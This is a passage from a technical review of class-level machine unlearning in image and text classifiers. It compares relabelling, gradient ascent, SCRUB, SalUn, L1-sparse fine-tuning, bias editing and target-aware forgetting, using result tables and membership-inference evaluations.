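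A second result explains why a rough value of $\beta$ may be good enough. Let $F(\beta)$ be the KL divergence between the retrained model's output and the tilted target. $F$ is convex, and its slope is the average similarity under the target minus the average similarity under the retrained model. At $\beta = 0$ the slope is negative whenever the retrained model gives more weight to similar classes than plain rescaling does. Every tilt up to the ideal one then improves on plain rescaling, and so does a moderate overshoot. The ideal value can't be known without retraining.

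### A test that looks at the neighbouring class

The thesis's MIA-NN membership test is now called CMIA, for class membership inference attack. It requires at least one model retrained without the class, and the main experiments use three.

For each remaining class, the tester trains a simple classifier to separate test images of that class from test images of the other remaining classes, using only the retrained model's score for that class. The tester then applies each classifier to images of the forgotten class and counts how many it accepts. The class whose classifier accepts the most is the nearest neighbour. For a CIFAR-10 model retrained without automobiles, that class is "truck", and its classifier accepts 90.10% of the automobile images. The tester then repeats the measurement for the edited model. A good result is a percentage close to the retrained model's, rather than the highest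 possible.

| Model | MNIST, 8 passing as 3 | CIFAR-10, automobile as truck | CIFAR-100, beaver as shrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 74.61 | 90.10 | 74.87 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 58.67 | 76.65 | 56.76 |
| Random labels | 46.11 | 35.18 | 11.08 |
| Boundary Unlearning | 9.23 | 21.53 | 13.73 |
| TREW | 71.25 | 83.63 | 71.42 |

Random labels give results far from the reference in all three cases, as the calculation for the cat photograph would suggest. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which uses no wrong labels, comes much closer. The random labels therefore seem to push the outputs away from those of a retrained model.

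The low scores for Boundary Unlearning are more surprising, since Boundary Shrink moves forgotten images toward the nearest class. Part of the reason may be that Chen and colleagues deliberately place them just across the new boundary, where the network's confidence is low. A classifier that has learned how high real trucks score as trucks would reject many of these images. Chen and colleagues believed that retrained networks also leave the images at the edges of other classes, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that the automobiles merge with the trucks.

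An outsider could run a version of the test without the original training images, by training one reference model on separate data and using only the edited model's output probabilities. In this version, the reference scored 83.1, random labels 26.1 and TREW 86.1. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) poses a related problem, in which an attacker must decide for each class whether the model has forgotten it, and includes random labels among its five targets.

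The same group designed both TREW and the test, and TREW directly adjusts the quantity that the test measures. The score depends heavily on the strength of the tilt, $\beta$. When the model had to forget automobiles, plain rescaling ($\beta = 0$) scored 47.2 and the default tilt scored 82.1, though the default raises the relative weight on "truck" only from 0.11 to 0.15. Setting $\beta = 15$ brought the score closer to the reference, at 87.8, but lowered retain accuracy by half a point. At $\beta = 20$ the score overshot the reference, reaching 98.6, and retain accuracy fell to 77.67%.

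TREW does less well against U-LiRA, a stronger attack that another group developed. The attacker tries to tell an edited model from a retrained one, so the ideal accuracy is 50%. It was right 96.79% of the time for random labels, 72.57% for fine-tuning on the retain set, and 71.12% for TREW. By this measure, TREW clearly improves on random labels but barely improves on fine-tuning. A variant of TREW that updates two randomly chosen layers did somewhat better, at 67.72%.

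Choosing the similarity scores separately for each image worsened the class-wise score from 82.1 to 65.6. A proposed explanation is that a retrained model treats all images in the forgotten class almost alike, so fitting differences between them adds detail that retraining would not produce. Boundary Shrink and MeGU may have the same problem, since both choose labels image by image.

Repeated forgetting requests are harder to handle than a single one. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 classes one after another, retain accuracy fell from 77.09% after the first removal to 72.62% after the last, and the average class-wise score fell from 96.29 to 87.07. Removing ten classes at once left retain accuracy higher, at 74.84%.

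### The next-best label for documents

In *Delete and Retain*, Goel and Sridhar (2025) compared assigning random labels with assigning the next-best label on three collections of text. Their classifier is much simpler than an image network. It counts words, gives rare words more weight and feeds the result directly into a linear head. The table gives accuracy on the remaining classes.

| Method | 20 Newsgroups | AG News | DBPedia |
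|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 93.73 | 95.65 | 98.43 |
| Random relabelling | 83.45 | 84.58 | 88.46 |
| Hessian Reassignment | 93.15 | 95.04 | 97.55 |

The paper also proposes its own method, Hessian Reassignment, which uses the curvature of the loss (the Hessian) to estimate in a single step how the weights would have differed without the deleted class. It then disables the output for that class, so that every document gets the highest-scoring remaining label. On documents of the deleted class, this label matched the retrained model's answer 88% to 90% of the time. The next-best label is therefore a good guess at what a retrained model would choose, at least in a linear model.

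The ten-point advantage over random relabelling is harder to interpret, because the two methods differ in more than their labels. The paper also omits an obvious comparison with the original classifier with only the output disabled, which might do nearly as well.

Goel and Sridhar's derivation of the weight step implies adding it to the weights, but their formula subtracts it. If their code also subtracts it, the step reinforces the deleted class, and the disabled output probably accounts for most of the forgetting.

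### What relabelling costs

*Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes random labelling as forcing the model to fit noisy supervision. The network learns incorrect labels, and the errors spread to images that resemble the forgotten ones.

In the running example, suppose training has already lowered the cat photograph's probabilities to 0.10 for cat, with 0.72 for dog and 0.18 for truck. The average push from random labels is now (−0.10, −0.22, +0.32) for cat, dog and truck. Each step adds the cat's feature vector $z$ to each class's row of weights in the head, multiplied by that class's push and the learning rate. A dog photograph with feature vector $z'$ therefore loses $0.54\, z \cdot z'$ times the learning rate from its lead over "truck". This reduction is larger when the network's features for the dog and the cat are more similar. With the tilted target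 of 0.86 for dog and 0.14 for truck, the push at the same point would be (−0.10, +0.14, −0.04), and the dog's lead would grow.

The measured damage varies widely. Graves and colleagues saw almost none, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that random labels reduced accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 data to 84.74%, ten points below retraining. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy on the retained data was 41.58%, against 63.32% for retraining.

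Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring the damage to similar classes by removing one kind of object from a broader class, such as rockets from a group of vehicles. In the rocket test, the Amnesiac baseline's retain accuracy was 3.71 points lower than MeGU's on one network. They attribute this gap to features that rockets share with the other vehicles, though they do not report results for those vehicles separately.

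Better labels reduce the damage to other classes, but the classifier still mislabels the forgotten images. A face classifier with a fixed list of names and no "none of these" option has to give the deleted person's photograph somebody else's name. Retraining has the same effect. Relabelling with the nearest class trains the classifier to make this mistake, and perhaps makes it more believable.

Finally, relabelling needs examples of what the operator is supposed to delete, so an operator that has already deleted the images cannot use it. Graves and colleagues point out that the operator must keep a copy of the sensitive data until the fine-tuning is over, and consider this acceptable because European law allows up to a month for erasure.

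## Fine-tuning to forget: raising the loss, training on the rest, and limiting which weights change

Relabelling requires the operator to choose a new label for each image in the forget set. Other forms of fine-tuning avoid this choice. The operator can keep the correct labels on the forget set and raise the loss on them, or train only on the remaining data. With any of these methods, the operator can also let only some of the weights change.

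### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training moves the weights $\theta$ against the gradient of the loss. Gradient ascent moves them along it, using only the forget set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(D_f)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The push on the scores is now prediction minus target, so for the cat photograph with its correct label it is

$$(0.90, 0.08, 0.02) - (1, 0, 0) = (-0.10,\; +0.08,\; +0.02)$$

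This first push is weak because the network is already confident. Di, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give this as one of the main reasons why plain gradient ascent often achieves little, in *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning*. But the push on "cat" is $p_{cat} - 1$, so it strengthens as the forgetting succeeds, from −0.50 at a cat probability of 0.50 to −0.90 at 0.10 and −0.99 at 0.01. The loss $-\log p_{cat}$ has no upper limit, so the training has no natural stopping point. With relabelling, by contrast, the push is largest at the start and vanishes once the output matches the target.

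The rest of the gradient raises the other classes' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so dog gains more than truck and its lead grows with every step. For a while, the network classifies cats much as a retrained network would, but if the ascent continues, it classifies every cat as a dog with near-certainty. Meanwhile, gradients of nearly full strength keep reaching the layers that all the classes share.

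Di and colleagues recorded such a collapse when they used gradient ascent to delete a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. (Their table seems to swap the headings for retain and test accuracy, since one of the columns headed "test" reaches 100%. The figures here assume that it does.) After eight epochs, the network correctly classified 96.56% of the forget set and 96.18% of the retain set. Accuracy fell to 89.66% and 89.00% after nine epochs, and to 23.74% and 24.24% after ten. The two fell together because the deleted images came from every class. When the forget set is a single class, accuracy should fall first on similar classes and then more generally.

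Gradient ascent may move the weights in the wrong direction even when it stops well short of collapse. Using an approximation based on the slope and curvature of the loss, Di and colleagues show that it reaches the retrained weights only if its step equals the difference between the original and retrained weights. Otherwise, it can leave the weights farther from the retrained ones than they were at the start.

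Gradient ascent needs no retained data and is fast. On CIFAR-100 it took about four seconds, compared with 27 minutes for retraining. However, its results depend heavily on the learning rate and on when the operator stops.

One way to remove the danger is to cap the loss. *Label-Agnostic Forgetting* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this in a method that needs no labels and raises a squared error $d$ measured on the network's features. It replaces $d$ with $d/(d+1)$, which stays below 1. The slope of this new loss is $1/(d+1)^2$, so the push to raise the error weakens as the error grows. Most methods for classifiers instead leave the loss unbounded and add a counterweight.

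### Adding the retained data, and smoothing the labels

The simplest counterweight is ordinary training on the retain set. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, call this combination NegGrad+ and minimise

$$L = \beta\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{D_r} \ell(f(x), y) \;-\; (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{D_f} \ell(f(x), y)$$

They report that a small $\beta$ quickly makes training diverge. In their larger experiments they set it to 0.9999, which gives the retain set almost ten thousand times the weight of the forget set. The difference in their effects on training is smaller than this because the retain term, as in relabelling, has almost no gradient until damage to the model begins, while the gradient on forgotten images grows towards full size. The total loss still has no minimum, since the forget loss can increase without limit.

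Kurmanji and colleagues consider NegGrad+ a strong baseline and encourage others to report it. If $\beta$ is badly balanced, the method can forget too little and also reduce accuracy on the other classes. In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, a CIFAR-10 network still recognised 8.10% of the test images in the forgotten class after NegGrad+, and its accuracy on the other classes fell from 95.53% to 92.17%. On CIFAR-100, the same method removed the class completely and lowered accuracy on the other classes by two points.

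Di and colleagues' method, UGradSL, also changes the labels on the forget set. Label smoothing normally moves a little of the target from the correct class to all $K$ classes:

$$t^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,t + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

UGradSL makes $\alpha$ negative. With three classes and $\alpha = -0.4$, the target for the cat photograph becomes (1.27, −0.13, −0.13), which is no longer a set of probabilities but still works in the loss formula. Gradient ascent on it gives a push of

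$$(0.90, 0.08, 0.02) - (1.27, -0.13, -0.13) = (-0.37,\; +0.21,\; +0.15)$$

The push on "cat" is nearly four times as strong as before, so smoothing fixes the slow start. Smoothing in effect mixes some relabelling into the ascent, because raising a loss in which the wrong labels have negative weight means training towards those labels. The ascent still has no end point, because the push on "cat" approaches −1.27 rather than zero as the cat probability approaches zero. Dog's lead over truck also still grows by 0.06 per unit of learning rate in this example, as it does under plain ascent, although Di and colleagues' intuition is that the extra term makes the network equally unsure of all the wrong answers.

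UGradSL therefore also relies on retained images, mixing them in as NegGrad+ does. Di and colleagues recommend giving them more than 90% of the weight. The basic version ends an epoch after one pass through the forget set, so it trains on only as many retained images as forgotten ones. A second version, UGradSL+, goes through the whole retain set and reuses the forgotten images as often as necessary. The difference matters in long runs. In the test with a random tenth of CIFAR-10, UGradSL's retain accuracy was 64.72% after 13 epochs and 0.20% after 14, while UGradSL+ still had 93.36%.

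The table gives their results for removing one whole class. Forget accuracy is measured on training images, and test accuracy is measured on unseen images of the remaining classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 forget | CIFAR-10 test | CIFAR-100 forget | CIFAR-100 test | ImageNet forget | ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 94.50 | 0.00 | 71.10 | 0.00 | 69.57 |
| Gradient ascent | 74.81 | 73.10 | 1.00 | 53.73 | 18.77 | 64.72 |
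| UGradSL | 5.01 | 86.78 | 33.41 | 70.34 | 0.00 | 65.94 |
| UGradSL+ | 0.00 | 94.29 | 0.00 | 72.12 | 0.00 | 66.84 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 95.22 | 69.93 | 77.97 | 43.41 | 68.24 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 77.29 | 94.13 | 99.33 | 71.46 | 47.58 | 69.25 |
| Random labels | 0.01 | 95.50 | 0.20 | 77.31 | 0.00 | 62.93 |
| SalUn | 9.26 | 80.49 | 0.10 | 75.02 | 0.00 | 62.72 |
| L1-sparse fine-tuning | 0.00 | 96.11 | 1.03 | 79.08 | 0.00 | 44.62 |

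UGradSL+ performs most consistently, though it took 3.37 minutes on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.07 for UGradSL. It is unclear how much the smoothing contributes, because both versions also add retained data and the comparison leaves out NegGrad+, which adds only the data. When Di and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between −0.1 and −0.9 for forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, UGradSL's average gap stayed between 2.10 and 2.77. This suggests that the retained images account for most of UGradSL's performance, at least on that task.

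### SCRUB: leaving a teacher and following it

In SCRUB, also by Kurmanji and colleagues, the original network is a fixed teacher, and the copy that learns to match it on retained images and differ from it on forgotten ones is the student. Let $d(x)$ be the KL divergence of the student's output from the teacher's on image $x$. The student minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{D_r}\big(\lambda_1\, d(x) + \lambda_2\, \ell(f(x), y)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{D_f} d(x)$$

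where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. On a forgotten image, the push on the scores is the student's output minus the teacher's. At the very beginning the outputs are identical and the push is zero, so something has to break the tie, presumably small differences in how the two copies process a batch. After that the push grows. For the cat photograph it approaches −0.90 on "cat", and like gradient ascent it never fades out.

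Kurmanji and colleagues tried the last term alone and found that it also degraded performance on the retained data. Training on the whole formula at once made the loss oscillate, because the two aims interfere. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass through the forget set, which moves the model away from the teacher, and a pass through the retain set, which moves it back. It finishes with extra passes through the retain set to repair the damage. To remove a class from CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Kurmanji and colleagues used two passes away from the teacher and three towards it. The forget set had about 4,000 images in batches of 512, so the two forgetting passes took about 16 steps in total.

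With so few steps, a small change in batch size or learning rate can make a big difference, which may be why results for SCRUB vary so much. In the earlier comparison on CIFAR-10, it destroyed nearly everything a network had learned. When Di and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100 with its published settings, test accuracy was excellent, but the network still recognised 69.93% of the forgotten class. The standard deviation was 49 points, so the method probably worked in some runs and did almost nothing in others.

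SCRUB does well when its settings suit the task. Kurmanji and colleagues trained an attacker to tell forgotten CIFAR-10 images from test images by their losses, with 50% accuracy meaning a perfect defence. After a class was removed from a ResNet-18, the attacker's accuracy was 52.20% for SCRUB, 69.57% for NegGrad+ and 75.57% for fine-tuning on the retain set. It was 71.10% for the original network and 49.33% for a retrained one.

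They also tested whether a network could unlearn a mistake. They swapped the labels of 50 images from each of two classes, trained a network on the result and then used the mislabelled images as the forget set. The original network confused the two classes in the test images 92.0 times on average. This fell to 79.3 after fine-tuning on the correctly labelled images, 69.0 after NegGrad+ and 19.7 after SCRUB, which was close to the 18.3 after retraining.

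An operator who has to delete only some images of a class may want less forgetting than SCRUB produces, because an unusually high error on those images would reveal the deletion. For this case, Kurmanji and colleagues save the network after every epoch. After the last epoch, they measure the network's error on held-out images of the same kind as the forget set, then return to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that value. In their main membership tests, they needed this rewinding only once, for a partial deletion.

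### Training only on the rest

Fine-tuning on the retain set needs no examples of the concept, so it remains possible after the operator has deleted them. It relies on the network forgetting the class once training no longer includes it. The speed of forgetting depends on how much probability the network assigns to the absent class on images of other classes.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.04 for cat, 0.95 for dog and 0.01 for truck. A training step with the label "dog" pushes these classes' scores by −0.04, +0.05 and −0.01 respectively. On images that the network has learned well, the cat probability may be nearer 0.001, so the push on the cat score is smaller too. By contrast, relabelling the cat images starts with a push of −0.90 on their cat score. Lowering the cat score on dog images also affects cat images only to the extent that the two share features.

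The results in the table fit this account. On CIFAR-100, Di and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs at the original learning rate, and the network still recognised 99.33% of the training images it was meant to forget. Its accuracy on the retained data was 99.96%, so fine-tuning had very little error to learn from. Kurmanji and colleagues likewise conclude that fine-tuning preserves performance but does not make the network forget. Someone who checks only the retained classes could easily miss this failure, because accuracy on them is almost perfect.

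Yet *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* used the same method to remove a CIFAR-10 class completely, while test accuracy on the other classes fell from 95.53% to 93.93%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 3%, and accuracy on the other classes dropped by almost five points. Larger steps probably explain both the better forgetting and the damage, since a network whose weights barely change will lose little of what it learned about any class. The learning rate and the number of epochs therefore matter, as does how well the network already fits the retain set.

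### The bias of the absent class

*Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, from May 2026, argues that retain-only training has a built-in shortcut. It lies in the offset $b_c$ that the head adds to the score of each class $c$, also called the bias. The gradient for the bias equals the gradient for the score, $p_c - t_c$. If class $c$ is absent from the training data, $t_c$ is zero for every example, and the update is

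$$b_c \leftarrow b_c - \eta\, p_c$$

Since $p_c$ is always positive, training on each retained image lowers the bias of the absent class. When the bias is low enough, the network stops predicting that class. In the opening example, subtracting 5 from the cat offset was enough.

The study introduces BiasShift to show how this can affect the usual scores. The method only subtracts a constant from the bias of the forgotten class. With a constant of 15 on CIFAR-10, forget accuracy fell from 93.20% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes rose slightly because the network could no longer mistake their images for the forgotten class. The edit took 0.018 seconds. Anyone who receives the weights can see which class is missing, since its bias is far below the rest.

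The study measures this trace as the gap between the bias of the forgotten class and the average bias of the other classes. It reports the gap on a percentage scale, as $100/(1+\text{gap})$. The table converts these percentages back to gaps for the removal of one CIFAR-10 class, and gives both accuracies on test images.

| Method | Forget | Retain | Bias gap | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.20 | 95.53 | 0.03 | – |
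| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 95.67 | 0.16 | 1,972 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.00 | 93.93 | 0.07 | 204 |
| Fine-tuning the head only | 0.00 | 95.98 | 0.12 | 69 |
| NegGrad+ | 8.10 | 92.17 | 0.14 | 189 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 95.66 | 0.64 | 314 |
| BiasShift | 0.00 | 96.14 | 14.97 | 0.018 |
| Two stages, no reversal | 0.00 | 95.96 | 0.16 | 10 |
| Two stages with reversal | 0.00 | 96.70 | 0.03 | 11 |
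| Lower limit on the bias | 0.00 | 95.89 | 0.03 | 40 |

The gaps are hard to reconcile with the claim that changes in the bias cause most of the forgetting. Fine-tuning leaves a gap of 0.07, which changes the odds between two classes by only about 7%. In the running example, the cat score leads the dog score by 2.42, so a shift of 0.07 would have no visible effect. A rough calculation also suggests that the bias changes little. Ten epochs on 45,000 images in batches of 256 take about 1,760 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an average cat probability of 0.001, the bias would fall by about 0.02. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, could make the drop ten times larger, but it would still be small.

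So the derivation gets the direction right, but the effect is too small to account for most of the forgetting. The row of weights $w_c$ is an obvious candidate for the rest. Its update on a retained image is $-\eta\, p_c\, z$, which, according to the study, has no fixed sign, unlike the bias update. But in a standard ResNet-18, the features are averages of non-negative values, so every entry of the row decreases or stays the same. On a cat image with features $z'$, the change in the row lowers the cat score by $z \cdot z'$ times as much as the change in the bias does. Fine-tuning only the head, which leaves the features unchanged, was enough to remove the class from the predictions.

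The study proposes two ways to keep the bias from revealing which class was forgotten. One adds a penalty to retain-only fine-tuning whenever the bias falls below a chosen limit. The network still forgot the class completely with this penalty, which is further evidence that forgetting does not require the bias to fall.

The other method freezes the feature extractor and trains the head in two stages. The first stage trains briefly on the forget set with correct labels, but reverses the gradient for the forgotten class's bias. The second repairs the head by training it on the retain set. The study's equations imply that the weight rows follow the ordinary gradient in the first stage and learn to recognise the class more strongly, although the study describes this stage as disrupting the network's decisions about the class. The class is more likely forgotten because the head starts to predict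 it too often and so assigns it a high $p_c$ on retained images, which the repair stage then pushes down hard. The variant without the reversal forgets just as completely, which fits this explanation. The reversal mainly changes the bias gap.

A small gap helps hide the forgotten class from someone who inspects only the biases, but it is undesirable if the aim is to match a retrained network. The retrained reference has a gap of 0.16, so an edited network with a gap of 0.03 is closer in this respect to the original network than to the reference.

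### SalUn: changing only the weights with large gradients

*SalUn* limits the damage by freezing part of the network. The operator:

1. computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set at the original weights $\theta_o$;
2. marks the weights whose gradient is at least as large, in absolute value, as a threshold $\gamma$;
3. fine-tunes only the marked weights, using random wrong labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set.

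In symbols, the mask $m$ is 1 for marked weights and 0 for the others, and the edited network is

$$\theta_u = \theta_o + m \odot \Delta\theta, \qquad m = \mathbb{1}\big(|\nabla_\theta L(D_f)| \geq \gamma\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. By default $\gamma$ is the median, so half the weights can change. That the network is confident about the forget set, and its gradients are tiny, does not matter here, because the median depends only on their order. The reasoning behind the method is that a large gradient marks a weight with a strong influence on the forgotten images. The same weight may of course matter just as much for other images, and the mask takes no account of that.

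The main test in *SalUn* was deleting random CIFAR-10 images. When a tenth of the data was deleted, random labeling had an average gap to retraining of 1.15 points with the mask and 7.15 without it. When half was deleted, the gaps were 2.65 and 6.65 points. Most of the difference when a tenth was deleted came from the membership score, where random labeling without the mask was 24 points from retraining. Di and colleagues got a very different result when they repeated the deletion of a tenth on the same type of network. After SalUn, the network misclassified 46.95% of the deleted images, compared with 8.07% after retraining. That is too much forgetting for this task, and test accuracy also fell to 77.22%.

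For whole classes, the mask seems to make little difference. In the head-bias study, SalUn and random labels both removed one CIFAR-10 class completely, with retain accuracies of 95.54% and 95.57%. On CIFAR-100, random labels did slightly better. Di and colleagues found SalUn clearly worse on CIFAR-10, where it left 9.26% of the class (standard deviation 14 points), and about equal on ImageNet. The mask may matter more in image generators. *SalUn* shows sample images in which a randomly chosen mask gives noisier results than a gradient-based one. In July 2026, Habbati and colleagues examined whether the choice of weights matters in classifiers.

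SalUn needs both the forget set and the retain set. Besides the usual settings for relabelling, the operator has to choose how many weights to freeze. If too many are frozen, the model may still recognise the class. If too few are frozen, the method is just relabelling.

### L1-sparse fine-tuning: shrinking whatever the retained data do not need

L1-sparse fine-tuning selects weights during training, not beforehand. As *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) describes it, the method starts from the original weights and uses only the retained data, with an added penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values:

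$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{D_r} \ell(f(x), y) + \gamma \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount, $\eta\gamma$ per step, regardless of its size. If shrinking a weight raises the loss on the retained classes, the gradient of that loss pushes it back. A weight that served only the forgotten class gets no such push, so it shrinks to zero. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set lacks this pull towards zero, though neither method needs the forget set.

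On CIFAR-100, Di and colleagues' network correctly classified 99.33% of the forgotten images after plain fine-tuning and 1.03% after fine-tuning with the L1 penalty. Test accuracy was 79.08%, eight points above the retrained reference, which suggests that the reference was rather weak. On ImageNet, the penalty also removed the class but cut test accuracy to 44.62%, compared with 69.57% for retraining.

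The value of $\gamma$ largely decides which of these happens. Di and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and searched for $\gamma$ between 0.00001 and 0.1. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, an unneeded weight of 0.02 shrinks to zero in 200 steps, a little more than one pass through the retained CIFAR-10 images. With $\gamma$ at 0.00001, it would take two million steps. If $\gamma$ is too small, the method behaves like plain fine-tuning and forget accuracy stays high. If it is too large, the network also loses weights that the other classes use, so retain and test accuracy fall even though forget accuracy is zero.

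## When the concept is broader or narrower than a class

In most of the experiments so far, the concept was a single class, the network had an output for that class, and the forget set contained all of the class's training images. In practice, the concept someone asks to remove may not match a class exactly. Zhu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) therefore distinguish three things that researchers usually treat as one: the labels of the forget set, the labels the network can output, and the concept it should forget.

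### Four cases

Their main example is the CIFAR-100 group "people" (baby, boy, girl, man and woman), one of twenty groups of five classes. The operator always receives the training images of boys and girls, but the network's labels and the concept vary.

| Case | Network's labels | Concept | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | 100 classes | boy and girl | none beyond ordinary class forgetting |
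| Target mismatch | 100 classes | people | the forget set lacks babies, men and women |
| Model mismatch | 20 groups | boy and girl | babies, men and women must keep the label "people" |
| Data mismatch | 20 groups | people | the forget set covers only part of the label "people" |

Two levels of labels allow eight combinations. Of the other four, Zhu and colleagues set aside two as impractical because the forget set would cover more than the concept, and they treat the remaining two as ordinary class forgetting.

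In target mismatch and data mismatch, the images outside the forget set still include babies, men and women, so they differ from the retain set. An operator who fine-tunes on all of these images keeps training the network on the concept it should forget.

### What the usual methods do

For CIFAR-10, which has no official groups, Zhu and colleagues paired the classes by hand: automobile with truck, cat with dog, deer with frog, airplane with bird, and, less convincingly, horse with ship. The forget set contains automobiles, and the broader concept is "vehicle", which here covers only automobiles and trucks.

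The table gives forget accuracy over the whole concept, with the average gap to the retrained reference in brackets. All figures come from the 2024 version and are means over several runs. The table omits SCRUB because its results are much better in the published version, including on the one-class task where it had collapsed. In model mismatch, the published results put SCRUB close behind TARF, the paper's own method.

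| Method | All matched | Model mismatch | Target mismatch | Data mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 87.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning on the rest | 4.66 (1.96) | 94.78 (5.06) | 52.23 (26.18) | 96.85 (48.23) |
| Random labels | 2.23 (1.54) | 48.25 (30.37) | 50.63 (25.06) | 73.62 (31.55) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.34 (2.67) | 6.49 (45.41) | 41.64 (21.23) | 9.82 (6.56) |
| L1-sparse fine-tuning | 0.00 (2.50) | 92.25 (4.14) | 49.55 (27.21) | 95.42 (48.51) |
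| TARF | 0.00 (0.97) | 89.91 (2.45) | 0.05 (1.09) | 0.00 (0.83) |

In model mismatch, gradient ascent forgets far too much. The resulting network puts an average of 6.49% of automobiles in the right group (5.76% in the single run that the paper reports first), compared with 87.76% for the retrained network. Georgiev, Park and colleagues call the underlying problem "missing targets". Gradient ascent is based on the assumption that the loss on forgotten examples should rise, but it may hardly rise under retraining if similar examples remain in the data.

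Fine-tuning looks much better here, with a gap of 5.06, but this is weak evidence of forgetting. An unedited network would have a gap of only about 8 if it recognised nearly every automobile and the membership test nearly always identified its training images.

In target mismatch, fine-tuning and random labels leave about half of the vehicle concept recognised, and that half is almost entirely trucks. The vehicle score averages automobiles and trucks equally, so fine-tuning's score of 52.23%, with 4.66% on automobiles, implies 99.80% on trucks. The same calculation gives 99.03% for random labels. Both methods removed automobiles, the class they were given, but not trucks, so the failure comes from the incomplete forget set.

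Data mismatch is worse for fine-tuning, because the remaining data includes trucks labelled "vehicle" and training on them reinforces that label. Gradient ascent does fairly well, because the damage to automobile recognition spreads to trucks, which the network should also forget in this case. By the same calculation, the five-group network recognises only about 13% of trucks after gradient ascent, which is the wrong outcome in model mismatch, where it should still recognise trucks.

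### Why similar images lose accuracy together

Zhu and colleagues attribute these results to distances between feature vectors. They measured how far each class lies from the centre of the forget set's features, then ran gradient ascent and recorded how the losses changed. Losses for classes closer to the centre changed more like those for the forgotten images.

Their CIFAR-100 scores allow a rough check on the "people" group. After gradient ascent on boys and girls, the hundred-class network's accuracy on babies, men and women was still about 36%, compared with an average of 96.87% on the 95 classes outside the group. In the twenty-group network, accuracy on those three classes fell to about 6%.

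The training signal helps to explain why shared labels make the spread so much worse. An ascent step on image $x$ changes the loss on another image $x'$ by approximately $\eta\,\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\nabla\ell(x')$. The part that comes from the head's weights is

$$\eta\,\big[(p-t)\cdot(p'-t')\big]\,(z\cdot z')$$

where $p$, $t$ and $z$ are the probabilities, target and features for $x$, and the primed symbols are those for $x'$. In the three-class example, $p-t$ is (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02) for the cat photograph and (0.04, −0.05, 0.01) for the dog photograph. Their product is about −0.008, so forgetting the cat slightly *lowers* the loss on the dog, as far as the head is concerned. If cats and dogs share the label "pet", the vectors become (−0.02, 0.02) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the product is positive. Forgetting the cat then raises the loss on the dog, and does so more strongly the more similar their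 features are. The smaller spread in networks with separate labels presumably comes from changes to the feature extractor.

Zhu and colleagues call the tendency of nearby examples to change together "representation gravity" and measure it as

$$I(x,y) = \big|\ell(f_{\theta}(x),y) - \ell(f_{\theta_t}(x),y)\big|$$

where $\theta$ are the original weights and $\theta_t$ the weights after a short period of forgetting. A high value suggests that $x$ lies close to the forget set. This provides a way to search the remaining data for images that the person making the request did not supply.

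The search works only if the network represents the concept's classes as similar. Zhu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to two classes from each CIFAR-100 group and listed the ten classes whose accuracy changed most. For some groups, the list missed other members. They give "aquatic mammals" and "fish" as groups that are hard to separate by appearance. A concept defined by ownership or function would probably be even harder to find this way.

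### TARF: finding, separating and restoring

Their method, target-aware forgetting (TARF), combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on selected images from the remaining data $D_{un}$:

$$L = -\,k(t)\,\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{D_f}\ell(f(x),y) \;+\; \frac{1}{|D_{un}|}\sum_{D_{un}}\tau(x,y,t)\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

The weight $k(t)$ controls the ascent and shrinks over time:

$$k(t) = \frac{k\,(T-t-t_0)}{T}$$

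where $T$ is the total number of epochs. The switch $\tau$ is 0 for every image before epoch $t_1$. From then on, it is 1 for images whose gravity is below a threshold $\beta$ and 0 for the others. The procedure has three phases:

1. **Finding.** For the first epoch, the operator only applies gradient ascent to the forget set, then compares each class's accuracy with its original value. The classes that fell most are presumed to belong to the concept.
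2. **Separating.** The operator continues the ascent and also trains on the remaining images, leaving out the classes found in the first phase. This second term pulls trucks back towards their correct label while the ascent pushes automobiles away.
3. **Restoring.** The ascent ends, and the operator trains only on the selected images. This is meant to undo excessive forgetting and bring the network closer to a retrained one.

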